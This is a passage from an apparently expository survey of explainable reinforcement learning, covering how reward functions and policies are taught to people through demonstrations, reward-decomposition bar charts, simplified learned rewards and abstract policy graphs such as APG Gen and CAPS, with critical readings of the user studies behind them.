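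The size of the class can also indicate how hard a test question is. If almost any weights would lead to the same path, a person can predict that path without knowing much about the robot. A question whose answer differs between c = 3 and c = 5 requires more precise knowledge.

Two online studies used three grid tasks: delivering packages, choosing between two goals, and deciding whether to pick up a skateboard that reduces the penalty for later steps. The difficulty measure worked well, since people were less accurate and less confident on questions it rated harder. Simple boards with clear patterns improved performance on difficult questions. However, Lee and colleagues compared them with boards they had deliberately made cluttered and dissimilar, so the benefit over an ordinary selection is probably smaller. Scaffolding had no strong effect.

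### Taking account of what the viewer expects

How much a demonstration teaches also depends on what the viewer already believes. After seeing the two-step detour, a viewer knows that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is, and may expect the robot to take a four-step detour as well. Seeing the robot walk through the mud corrects this expectation. A viewer who already thought that c was 3 would learn nothing from the same clip. In 2022, Lee and colleagues built this counterfactual reasoning into their method by choosing demonstrations that differed from what a viewer would probably expect at that point in the lesson. People got better at questions about later concepts but worse at questions about early ones. Lee and colleagues later suggested that the lesson may have moved on too quickly, with no tests along the way to show who needed more help.

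Their 2024 method adds those tests. It keeps a large set of possible beliefs about the weights, known as particles, and gives each a probability. A demonstration reduces the probability of only the beliefs that are inconsistent with it, more sharply the further they are from the boundary. This handles conflicting evidence better than exact elimination does. Suppose the robot has refused a four-step detour, so the model has ruled out any c above 4, and the person then predicts a four-step detour in a test. Under exact elimination, almost no belief fits both the demonstration and the prediction. The particle model can shift its probabilities back towards higher values of c, and it starts over if the conflict is too severe.

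A lesson on mud then goes as follows:

1. The person sees demonstrations that add one inequality at a time, such as c ≥ 2 and then c ≤ 4.
2. The person draws the path they expect on a new board. The board looks different from the earlier ones and contains distracting details, so copying a previous path is not enough.
3. If the path is wrong, the person sees it next to the correct one, followed by a further demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding.
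4. The person answers another question on the same point, and this repeats until they get one right.

Lee and colleagues report that this reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward that the robot would lose by following the person's path instead of its own, so smaller mistakes can reduce it considerably even if people get only a few more paths exactly right.

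Viewers can also choose some of the demonstrations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar in which combining demonstrations requested by viewers with ones selected by the system gave the best results, both in viewers' performance and in their own ratings.

A further proposal calculates the surprise in each move directly. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They draw many reward functions from the viewer's estimated beliefs and score an action by the ratio

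P(a | s, true reward) / average of P(a | s, sampled reward).

If the agent takes a detour with probability 0.9 and the detour's average probability under the viewer's beliefs is 0.3, the score is 3. If the viewer already expects the detour with probability 0.9, the score is 1. The method then plans a whole demonstration to maximise the total score. Unlike the driving study's method, it does not need a fixed list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. However, the chosen demonstration could include an unusual move because it leads to a surprising situation, and the viewer might mistake that move for normal behaviour. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with three goals and report that it teaches simulated learners better than their baselines. They have not yet compared it with other machine-teaching methods or tested it on people.

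### Learning from mistakes

All these lessons contain only correct behaviour. Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to correct it, which can help the pupils remember the material later. In a thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried this with two of the grid tasks from the earlier studies.

Thirty-nine people saw the same demonstrations and practised on the same boards. A control group of 14 predicted the robot's path. Another 13 predicted the path and explained their predictions in writing. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it, and drew and explained the correct one. The incorrect paths came from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

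The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in their scores on either test, in how much their scores changed between tests, or in how helpful or tiring they found the practice. Narayan nevertheless suggests that explaining and correcting errors improves memory, because both of those groups gave more correct answers on the later test while the control group gave fewer. With 8 to 12 people left in each group, such a difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59). Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

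The written explanations provide more direct evidence of how people reason than the optional comments in earlier studies. Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, for example by saying that a reward was not worth the extra distance. Only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The others mainly restated the task, commented on how well they understood it or gave answers that fitted no category. Lage and colleagues also found that reward inference was more common than imitation on coloured grids. But both of Narayan's tasks were simple grids, and the lessons were designed to teach one trade-off at a time, which may have encouraged people to think about trade-offs. People who reasoned about rewards also made better predictions than most of the others, but two imitators are too few to show which way of learning works better.

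## Explaining reward functions to people who are not experts

Developers can also describe an agent's reward function to people directly instead of having them infer it from demonstrations, but people still have to work out what the rewards mean for each choice. If an agent in a racing game swerves, it may be taking a shorter line to the finish or avoiding a crash. Its Q-values show how strongly it prefers to swerve but not why, because each Q-value combines all the expected rewards in one number.

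### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

*Reward decomposition* keeps the different kinds of reward separate. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write the reward as a sum of named types c, which makes the Q-value a sum as well:

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a) and Q^π(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a).

Q_c^π(s, a) is the expected future reward of type c if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total across reward types. A person sees a bar chart for each action, with one bar per reward type.

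Suppose Pac-Man can go right, towards ghosts he can eat, or left, towards a long row of pellets.

| Reward type | Right | Left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | 120 | 200 | −80 |
| Eating ghosts | 260 | 40 | +220 |
| Dying | −60 | −90 | +30 |
| Total | 320 | 150 | +170 |

Pac-Man goes right. The last column shows that he does so mostly for the ghosts, gives up some pellets and is also slightly safer.

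Three differences are easy to read, but some agents have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the computer game Dota 2 with over ten reward types. They therefore look for a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the fewest advantages that are enough to justify the choice:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here the only one is the loss of pellets, so the total is d = 80.
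2. Add up the advantages, starting with the largest, until the sum exceeds d. The ghosts alone are enough, since 220 is more than 80.
3. Leave out the smallest advantage on this list and call the sum of the rest v. Then add up the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed v. These show why every advantage on the list is necessary. In this case nothing remains after leaving out the ghosts, so v = 0 and the pellets are enough.

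According to the explanation, Pac-Man moves right to go after the ghosts, even though he loses pellets. The explanation omits the lower risk of dying because he would have moved right even without that benefit.

Suppose instead that going right would earn only 110 points from ghosts. The advantage from ghosts falls to 70, less than the 80 points lost in pellets. Adding the 30 points for safety brings the total to 100, so the explanation needs both advantages. Without safety, v = 70. The pellet loss exceeds this, so the explanation must include it too. The explanation then covers all three reward types and is no shorter than the full chart.

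The explanation's length also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If each of four ghosts had its own reward type and contributed 55 points to the original advantage of 220, the explanation would have to list two ghosts, even though the choice and the total Q-values would be the same.

### Training the parts together

The bars can mislead if the agent learns each part separately. An earlier method, HRA, does this to speed up learning. It updates each part towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′), as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on.

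Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15 that ended the game. The agent reached the square next to the treasure and then kept walking into a wall. With a discount factor of 0.99, bumping into the wall reduced the expected treasure reward only from 15 to 14.85, because the agent could still take the treasure one step later. It also kept the game going, so the estimate for gold still included the reward for fetching it. The total therefore combined rewards from two plans that the agent could not both carry out.

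The method of Juozapaitis and colleagues first finds a⁺, the next action with the highest total value, and then updates every part towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), so that all the parts describe the same future behaviour. They proved that when the agent stores its estimates in a table, this method converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each part.

The bar charts helped Juozapaitis and colleagues find problems in the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander. Designers had added small rewards to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. The charts showed that these extra rewards determined nearly all the agent's choices, while the penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. HRA also produced large positive estimates for penalties that could only be negative. They traced these estimates to small errors early in training, which later updates amplified. These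 case studies were meant for developers, who know what to look for in such a chart.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four parts of a map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. The reward was divided into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort and destruction of a town.

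Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time, they predicted what it would attack and then saw what it did. A control group saw nothing else. Of the other three groups, one also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars for each action, and one saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but bars may still help without maps. When Anderson and colleagues compared the two groups that had bars with the two that did not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). These comparisons used all 124 people, so they were more likely to detect an effect than a comparison of two groups, which used only about half of them.

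The bars and the maps helped people notice different things. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was close to death had seen maps.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. This was a real flaw in the agent's estimates, caused by the training method. The agent learned the value of its behaviour during training, when it sometimes attacked allies at random in order to explore. The finished agent attacked allies only when it had no other option, but its estimates still included those random attacks.

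People who described the agent better were not consistently better at predicting its actions. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. For four other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group, which received no explanations, predicted correctly.

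In three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant simply expected the agent to attack the weakest enemy, which was correct, while some people with both explanations tried to take every map and bar into account. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so people who don't need them can ignore them.

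### Combining reward bars with selected states

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so someone has to choose which decisions to show. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues selected states either by importance, with HIGHLIGHTS, or at random from recorded play, which favours common states. They showed each selection with and without bars, which made four conditions. People without bars saw short videos, while those with bars saw still images because the bars change from one state to the next.

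The researchers ran one study with simulated cars, analysing answers from 127 people, and another with Pac-Man, analysing answers from 159. The cars earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. The "Fast and Furious" car, for example, received 8, 5 and 1 points for these. Participants saw eight situations for each car or five for each Pac-Man agent. For each pair of reward types, they then said which one the agent prioritised, or that it had no preference.

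The bars significantly improved people's answers in both the car study (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and the Pac-Man study (p < 0.001), whichever way the researchers had selected the states. HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars (p = 0.002). Among people with bars, the selection of states made no significant difference overall. In the earlier study of saliency maps, by contrast, the selection of states had mattered more than the maps.

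HIGHLIGHTS may still have helped with agents whose priorities were close. The table shows the average success rates for two of them.

| What people saw | "Fast and Furious" car | Pac-Man that preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

The researchers chose these two agents after seeing the results, and the car's figures have wide, overlapping margins of error in the two conditions with bars. The combination therefore needs a separate test.

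The task also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to say which rewards an agent preferred, and the bars showed the rewards it expected. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which were the numbers the bars displayed. The study did not test whether bars help people predict an agent's next move.

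For Pac-Man, people saw bars only for the action the agent had chosen, which can hide the reason for the choice. In the example above, suppose the rest of the maze adds 1,000 points to the pellet reward for both directions. For going right, the pellet bar would then show 1,120 points and the ghost bar 260. A person who saw only these bars would conclude that Pac-Man went right for the pellets, although the pellets favoured going left.

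Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA, so each bar shows the reward expected if the agent pursues only that type of reward afterwards. The bars add up to the totals the agent uses to choose an action, but they may overstate what it will collect.

### Reward functions without named parts

Reward bars require a designer who can name the parts of the reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward function, so developers train a neural network to estimate rewards from people's demonstrations or from their choices between pairs of trajectories. The network produces a single number for each step, without named parts to show as bars.

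Such a network can pick up the wrong cue. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car that learns from human drivers. A dashboard light comes on whenever a driver brakes, so the network might learn to reward braking when the light is on rather than when there is an obstacle ahead. Watching an agent trained on this reward may reveal that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the reward or the agent's training. Michaud and colleagues therefore examined reward networks directly.

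They trained networks to reproduce reward functions they already knew, which should be easier than learning from people. In one grid world, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and it covered the block when it got there. A saliency map showed that the network relied mostly on the picture of the grid after each move and hardly at all on the picture before it. But the network needed the earlier picture to determine where the covered block had been.

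Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 1 point whenever it could see no goal block, and tested this with pictures they made by hand:

| Picture | Correct reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Negative |

The saliency map suggested a hypothesis and the handmade pictures confirmed it, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using such maps.

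The wrong rule still did little harm in a new grid world with goals in both corners. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, and agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one. The rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would learn to go to that object. Michaud and colleagues conclude that inspecting a reward function can show when its output will change, but not directly how this will affect an agent's behaviour.

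They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The network relied mostly on the score display, since any change in the score meant the agent had just earned a point. After the researchers removed the display, the network's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on the noisy reward still performed comparably.

### Rewriting a reward function in a simpler form

Two reward functions can look very different and still favour the same behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching square D at the end of a corridor with squares A, B, C and D. A second reward function also gives it 1 point for every step to the right and takes away 1 point for every step to the left. Every route from A to D has three more steps to the right than to the left, so the extra points always add up to 3 and cannot make one route better than another. Someone reading the second function might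 still think the robot is supposed to keep moving.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this fact to simplify reward functions before showing them to people. They replace the original reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives every state a number. This change, which researchers call potential shaping, never alters which policy is best, even if the environment behaves differently. In the corridor, ignoring discounting, let Φ be the number of squares left to D. A step from A to B then earns 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 points, a step back earns −1 + 3 − 2 = 0, and the last step earns 11 + 0 − 1 = 10. Only the reward for reaching D remains.

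For larger tasks, a neural network learns Φ. It is trained to produce a reward function that either has as many values near zero as possible or changes little from step to step. The method only needs to query the original reward function, so it works regardless of that function's internal structure.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on 10 × 10 grids. When they deliberately obscured a simple reward function in this way, the method recovered something close to the original. Reward functions learned from preferences or demonstrations remained hard to read, although goals learned from preferences became somewhat more visible. In a task where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, learned reward functions became much simpler but were still noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the noise probably reflects real errors in what the network had learned. They judged the results from plots, so their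 study does not show whether other people would understand the simplified functions.

Another way to explain a learned reward function is to compare the rewards it gives to a trajectory and an altered version of it. Suppose a delivery robot takes six steps, one of them through a patch of mud, and the reward function gives −9 points. An altered route takes eight steps around the mud and gets −8. If the function subtracts 1 point for each step, it subtracts 3 more for the mud. Someone who believes that mud ruins the packages would see at once that this penalty is too small. The comparison works best when the two routes differ in only one respect. If the altered route also passed a charging station, the viewer could not tell how much of the difference came from the mud.

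### Which explanations people understand

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned to compare six ways to explain a reward function. The table applies them to a delivery robot.

| Explanation | What a person would see |
|---|---|
| Full reward function | Every feature with its weight |
| Subset of features | Only the most important features and weights |
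| Abstraction | Broader concepts, such as "difficult ground" for mud, sand and gravel |
| Demonstrations | The best and worst routes |
| Policy summary | The robot's behaviour in important states |
| Reward decomposition | Bars for each action in selected states |

The first three describe the reward function itself, and the others show what it means for behaviour. Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions to work better for simple tasks and behaviour for complex ones. They also proposed measuring understanding in several ways, because someone may know the weights without being able to plan with them. In one measure, people draw the route they think is best, and it is scored by how much less reward it would earn than the actual best route.

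*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that reward functions with more features were harder to understand and required more mental effort. Showing the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, contrary to what Sanneman and Shah had expected in 2021, but showing all or nearly all of it increased people's workload. Abstractions were the next most effective approach. When the reward function was complex, people who saw abstractions reported less workload and rated the explanations more favourably.

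*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes a wider series of experiments with the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Some also varied the number of tasks people did at once and the number of agents. Abstractions offered a promising compromise, but they had to suit the task and the person. Describing a reward function directly also requires features that people can understand, and a neural network trained on images may have none.

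People had to design these abstractions by hand. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) generated them automatically and measured the complexity and distortion of each. *Complexity* is how much information the groups preserve about the original features, in bits. *Distortion* is the average squared error of the best possible guess at the reward by someone who knows only the group.

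For example, suppose four equally likely squares are worth 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.748 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.6 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.025 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.6 | 1 bit | 0.745 |
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |

The second and third groupings are equally complex, but only the second tells a person which squares are good.

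Sanneman and colleagues then tested whether complexity predicts workload and distortion predicts understanding. Participants saw a 5 × 5 grid with its squares sorted into one to eight coloured groups. They ranked features of the reward function by importance, drew the best path and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Each person did this for two grids, one where rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square and one where they were random. The following correlations come from the 45 people whose answers the researchers kept. A correlation of −1 would mean that one quantity always falls as the other rises.

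| Relationship | Steady grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking of features | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and quality of the path | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 | 0.53 |

All of these except the 0.23 were statistically significant. When the researchers combined the two grids and allowed for differences between people, all three relationships were significant. In a second experiment, where rewards depended on colours, distortion again predicted how well people ranked the features, but not the quality of their paths. The explanations in this experiment were harder to read, so a good grouping may not help if the display is confusing.

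*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how accurately a reward function reflects a person's preferences. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) examines whether explanations help people correct a reward function. Twelve people gave demonstrations to correct a robot's faulty reward function without guidance, after seeing what the robot would do, or after an explanation based on features of the task. Only the demonstrations that followed explanations improved the reward function on average. The gain was small, at 0.021 on a normalised scale, and depended on a method that weighted some demonstrations more than others. Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. Five people preferred the explanations, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour and two preferred no guidance.

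### When the agent does not follow its reward function

A reward function specifies what earned points in training. Someone who understands it perfectly can work out what an ideal agent would do, but the trained agent may have learned to do something else. The path-drawing test of Sanneman and colleagues has the same limit. It compares a person's path with the best possible one, so a perfect score means that the person can predict an ideal agent, but not necessarily the trained one.

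Juozapaitis and colleagues trained several LunarLander agents on the same reward function. The agents that learned the parts of the reward together landed safely every time, while the HRA agent never learned to land and steered into crashes. An explanation of the reward function alone would have been the same for all of them. An agent can also perform well throughout training and still pursue a different goal in new situations.

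Training can also produce priorities that are hard to guess from the size of the rewards. One of Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man agents received 1 point for a pellet, 5 for a power pellet and at least 20 for a ghost, with no extra weight on any of them. It concentrated on pellets because the maze contains so many of them. Jenner and Gleave also warn that simplifying a reward function through potential shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original function may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

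Reward bars reflect the agent's behaviour more closely because they show its estimates of future reward. In LunarLander, they showed that the HRA agent preferred to leave its engines off shortly before a crash because it expected to avoid penalties for using fuel, high speed and instability. But the bars are only as accurate as those estimates. If a Pac-Man agent has never learned that a ghost may be around a corner, its bar for dying will be close to zero just before the ghost catches it.

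## Abstracting a policy into a small graph of states

Clips and reward bars show an agent one moment at a time. A viewer may see Pac-Man eat a power pellet in one clip and chase a ghost in another without learning whether eating the pellet usually leads to the chase. An *abstract policy graph* shows how situations follow one another. Each node is an abstract state, meaning a group of states in which the agent behaves similarly. Each edge gives the probability that the agent moves from one group to another.

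Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs and an algorithm for building them. The algorithm needs the trained policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, so it works with agents trained in many ways. However, the agent must always take the same action in the same state, and someone has to describe each state by features that are either present or absent.

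### Splitting states into groups

The algorithm, APG Gen, has six steps:

1. Collect transitions, each with a state, the action taken and the next state. Transitions from training will do, but the algorithm discards any in which the finished agent would have acted differently.
2. Group the transitions by action.
3. Within each group, score how much each feature shifts the value of the states.
4. Find the feature and group with the highest score. If the score exceeds a threshold, split that group into states with the feature and states without it.
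5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no score exceeds the threshold. Each remaining group becomes a node.
6. Count where the transitions from each node lead. If 30 of a node's 40 transitions lead to node B, the edge to B gets a probability of 0.75.

The score for feature f in group c is

I_f(c) = (q_f0 − q_f1) × √(p_f0 × p_f1),

where q_f0 and q_f1 are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p_f0 and p_f1 are the shares of the group that these states make up.

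Suppose half of a group lacks a feature and has an average value of −6, while the other half has the feature and averages −2. The score is (−6 + 2) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −2. Its magnitude is 2, so a threshold of 1 forces a split. The minus sign means the feature raises the value.

Ideally, the algorithm would compare everything the agent goes on to do from each state, but that takes too much computation. Topin and Veloso use the value instead because it sums up the expected future. States with similar values usually have similar futures. But if Pac-Man goes right in two states and expects 300 points in both, from ghosts in one and from pellets in the other, the algorithm has no basis for separating them.

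The score can also be too low for features that matter. If only 2% of a group has the feature in the example above, the same difference of 4 points gives a score of 4 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.56, which is too low for a split. The graph can therefore hide a rare danger inside a large node. The score can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a state is worth −2 when a machine's two switches are in the same position and −6 when they aren't. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is −4 for each position of either switch, so both switches score zero and the algorithm never splits on them.

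### A production task with four items

Topin and Veloso tested their method on PrereqWorld, a simplified production task they designed. The agent has to make a particular item, but some items require others, and making an item usually uses up the ones it requires. The agent loses 1 point for every action except the one that completes the target item, so the best policy takes as few actions as possible.

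In their four-item example, item 1 is the target. Making it requires items 3 and 4, and making item 3 requires item 4. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4 but isn't needed for anything. In this version, making an item always uses up whatever it requires. There are 16 possible states, and eight of them include item 1 and end the task. The other eight come in pairs that differ only in whether the agent has item 2, which makes no difference to what it does:

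| Items the agent has, apart from item 2 | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make item 4 | −3 |
| 4 | Make item 3, which uses up item 4 | −2 |
| 3 | Make item 4 again | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | Make item 1 | 0 |

Grouping by action produces three groups. The states in which the agent makes item 1 all have the same value, and so do those in which it makes item 3. But the group for making item 4 contains states with values of −3 and −1, depending on whether the agent has item 3. The agent has item 3 in half of these states, so item 3 gets a score of magnitude 2 × 0.5 = 1.

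With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm splits this group and produces a chain of four nodes: make item 4, make item 3, make item 4 again, make item 1. An operator can check the chain against the rules of the task. For example, the last node contains only states in which the agent has items 3 and 4, the two items needed to make item 1.

### What the Markov assumption costs

The graph is a Markov chain, so the probability of each next node depends only on the current node. This simplifies prediction but leaves out how the agent reached the current node.

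In the four-item task, the algorithm as written does not split the mixed group. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to 1 for PrereqWorld, and the score for item 3 is exactly 1, which does not exceed it. If each of the eight states contributes one transition, the node for making item 4 then leads to making item 3 half the time and to making item 1 the other half.

Each of these probabilities is correct as an average over the node. But an agent that starts with nothing always makes items 4, 3, 4 and 1, in that order, and the graph gives this sequence a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. The graph also allows the agent to go straight from its first item 4 to item 1, which is impossible, or to alternate between items 3 and 4 for a long time. These errors come from combining states that share a next action but lead to different actions after it.

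Such errors seem to have been uncommon in the larger tasks that Topin and Veloso tested. They generated random tasks with 15 items, or 32,768 states, and gave the algorithm transitions from half of the non-terminal states. When actions had fixed results, the graph consistently predicted the agent's later actions correctly. When chance determined which items the agent used up, accuracy fell gradually as the graph predicted further ahead.

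They also tested whether the graph identifies the features that matter in a given state. With only 10% of the states, it correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time. With 80% of the states, accuracy rose to 98.7%. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. If only a few of the 15 features matter in a typical state, always answering "unimportant" would also be accurate most of the time.

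Topin and Veloso's graphs stayed small as the number of states in the task increased from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They suggest that the size of a graph depends mainly on how many actions the task takes. They had limited the tasks to about two actions per item, so even the one with a billion states took only about 60 actions. A long game with many unpredictable events could need a much larger graph.

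Topin and Veloso showed that the graphs can be small and fairly accurate, but not whether people can use them. They did not report any tests with people, although they were already working on a user study.

### Clustering and labelling the nodes

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) designed Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries (CAPS) for people with no training in machine learning. CAPS produces policy graphs with a written label on each node. It can also handle continuous features, such as speed, and agents that randomise their actions.

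Their main example is Mountain Car, in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to build momentum. At each step, it can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast.

CAPS records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups them with the clustering algorithm CLTree. CLTree scatters artificial data points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree separates out regions where real points are concentrated, and these regions become the clusters. Cutting the tree off closer to the top gives fewer, larger clusters. CAPS also includes the agent's action and the state's value in the data, because similar states can require different actions.

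A graph built from so few steps can easily miss rare situations. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each step, 500 independent steps have only about a 39% chance of including it.

CAPS labels the nodes with predicates, simple statements supplied by the user that are true or false in each state, such as "at the bottom" or "moving left slowly". A label includes every predicate that is true in more than a certain share of the node's states. Suppose the cut-off is 30% and a node has 20 states. The car is at the bottom in 18 of them and on the left slope in two, and it is moving slowly left in 11 and slowly right in nine. The label will include the bottom of the valley and both directions, but not the left slope. CAPS joins predicates with "and" if they tend to be true in the same states, and otherwise with "or".

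An earlier method by Hayes and Shah used a predicate only if it held in every state of a group, and often found none that did. The cut-off avoids this problem, but a CAPS label may be false for some of the states it covers.

CAPS also highlights critical nodes, where the agent's choice seems to matter most. For agents that randomise, these are the 10% of nodes with the lowest average policy entropy. In the Mountain Car graph, one critical node is high on the left slope, where the car stops accelerating and lets gravity carry it back down. The 10% rule ranks nodes only against one another, so it highlights some nodes even if no choice in the task matters much.

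### Choosing the size of the graph

A larger graph can represent the agent more accurately but is harder to read. McCalmon and colleagues choose the height at which to cut the tree by minimising

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes.

CAPS calculates the value error as the mean squared difference between the average value of each node's states and an estimate based on the values of the nodes that follow it. The action entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a node. The constant α sets the penalty for each extra node. The following table uses invented figures with α = 0.1.

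| Nodes | Value error | Action entropy | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

CAPS would choose the graph with eight nodes. But the three terms have no common unit, so the choice depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by 10, the best policy would stay the same, but the value errors would be 100 times as large. The totals would become 121.2, 41.1 and 12.1, and CAPS would choose 20 nodes. The user would have to adjust α to get the eight-node graph again.

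The published formula for the estimate also leaves out the reward for the current step, so even a perfectly accurate graph would have a value error of 1 in a task with a reward of -1 per step.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, plotted value error and action entropy for graphs of different sizes. Both fell as the number of nodes increased, but eventually by too little to justify adding more.

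They measured *fidelity* as the share of the agent's actions that matched those in the graph. For each of five tasks, they ran the agent for about 2,000 steps and averaged the results over ten graphs. CAPS matched or beat both Topin and Veloso's graphs and those from an older clustering method in every task except one with a simple grid, where Topin and Veloso's graph did better. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent in that task was predictable enough for the graph to store its action in each state. Fidelity was similar for agents trained with two different algorithms.

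Like people's prediction accuracy, fidelity depends mostly on common situations, so a graph can score highly even if it is wrong about rare dangers.

### Labels or better groups

McCalmon and colleagues report that people interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time with CAPS graphs, compared with 10% for the next best method. These figures cover only the 20 participants in each group who took longest to answer. Among all participants, the figures were 70% and 16%.

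The participants were online workers, most of whom saw a policy graph for Mountain Car and a picture of the car in one of three positions. They chose the node that matched the picture, learned the correct answer, and then chose the agent's likely next action. The control group saw no graph and answered only the question about the action. The 2022 paper reports 120 participants, but the groups add up to 163, the number in the 2023 version.

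| What people saw | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Older clustering method, with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph, with text labels | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

People without a graph did far worse than the 33% expected from guessing among three actions, probably because the agent's behaviour in Mountain Car is counterintuitive. Even people who saw Topin and Veloso's graph did slightly worse than chance.

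The improvement in finding the right node probably comes mostly from the labels. Topin and Veloso's nodes had no descriptions in this study, so people had almost nothing to match with the picture of the car. They did better when the nodes had pictures, and better still with text. This part of the result is therefore weak evidence that CAPS groups states better.

When predicting the next action, 87% of people answered correctly with CAPS and only 28% with Topin and Veloso's graph. This gap is harder to interpret because everyone knew the correct node by then, so failing to find it can't directly explain the difference. The labels may have helped people understand why the car would coast or accelerate away from its goal. But the graphs also grouped states and displayed actions differently, which could also have contributed. CAPS put actions and their probabilities on the edges, while Topin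 and Veloso's graph put actions beside the nodes.

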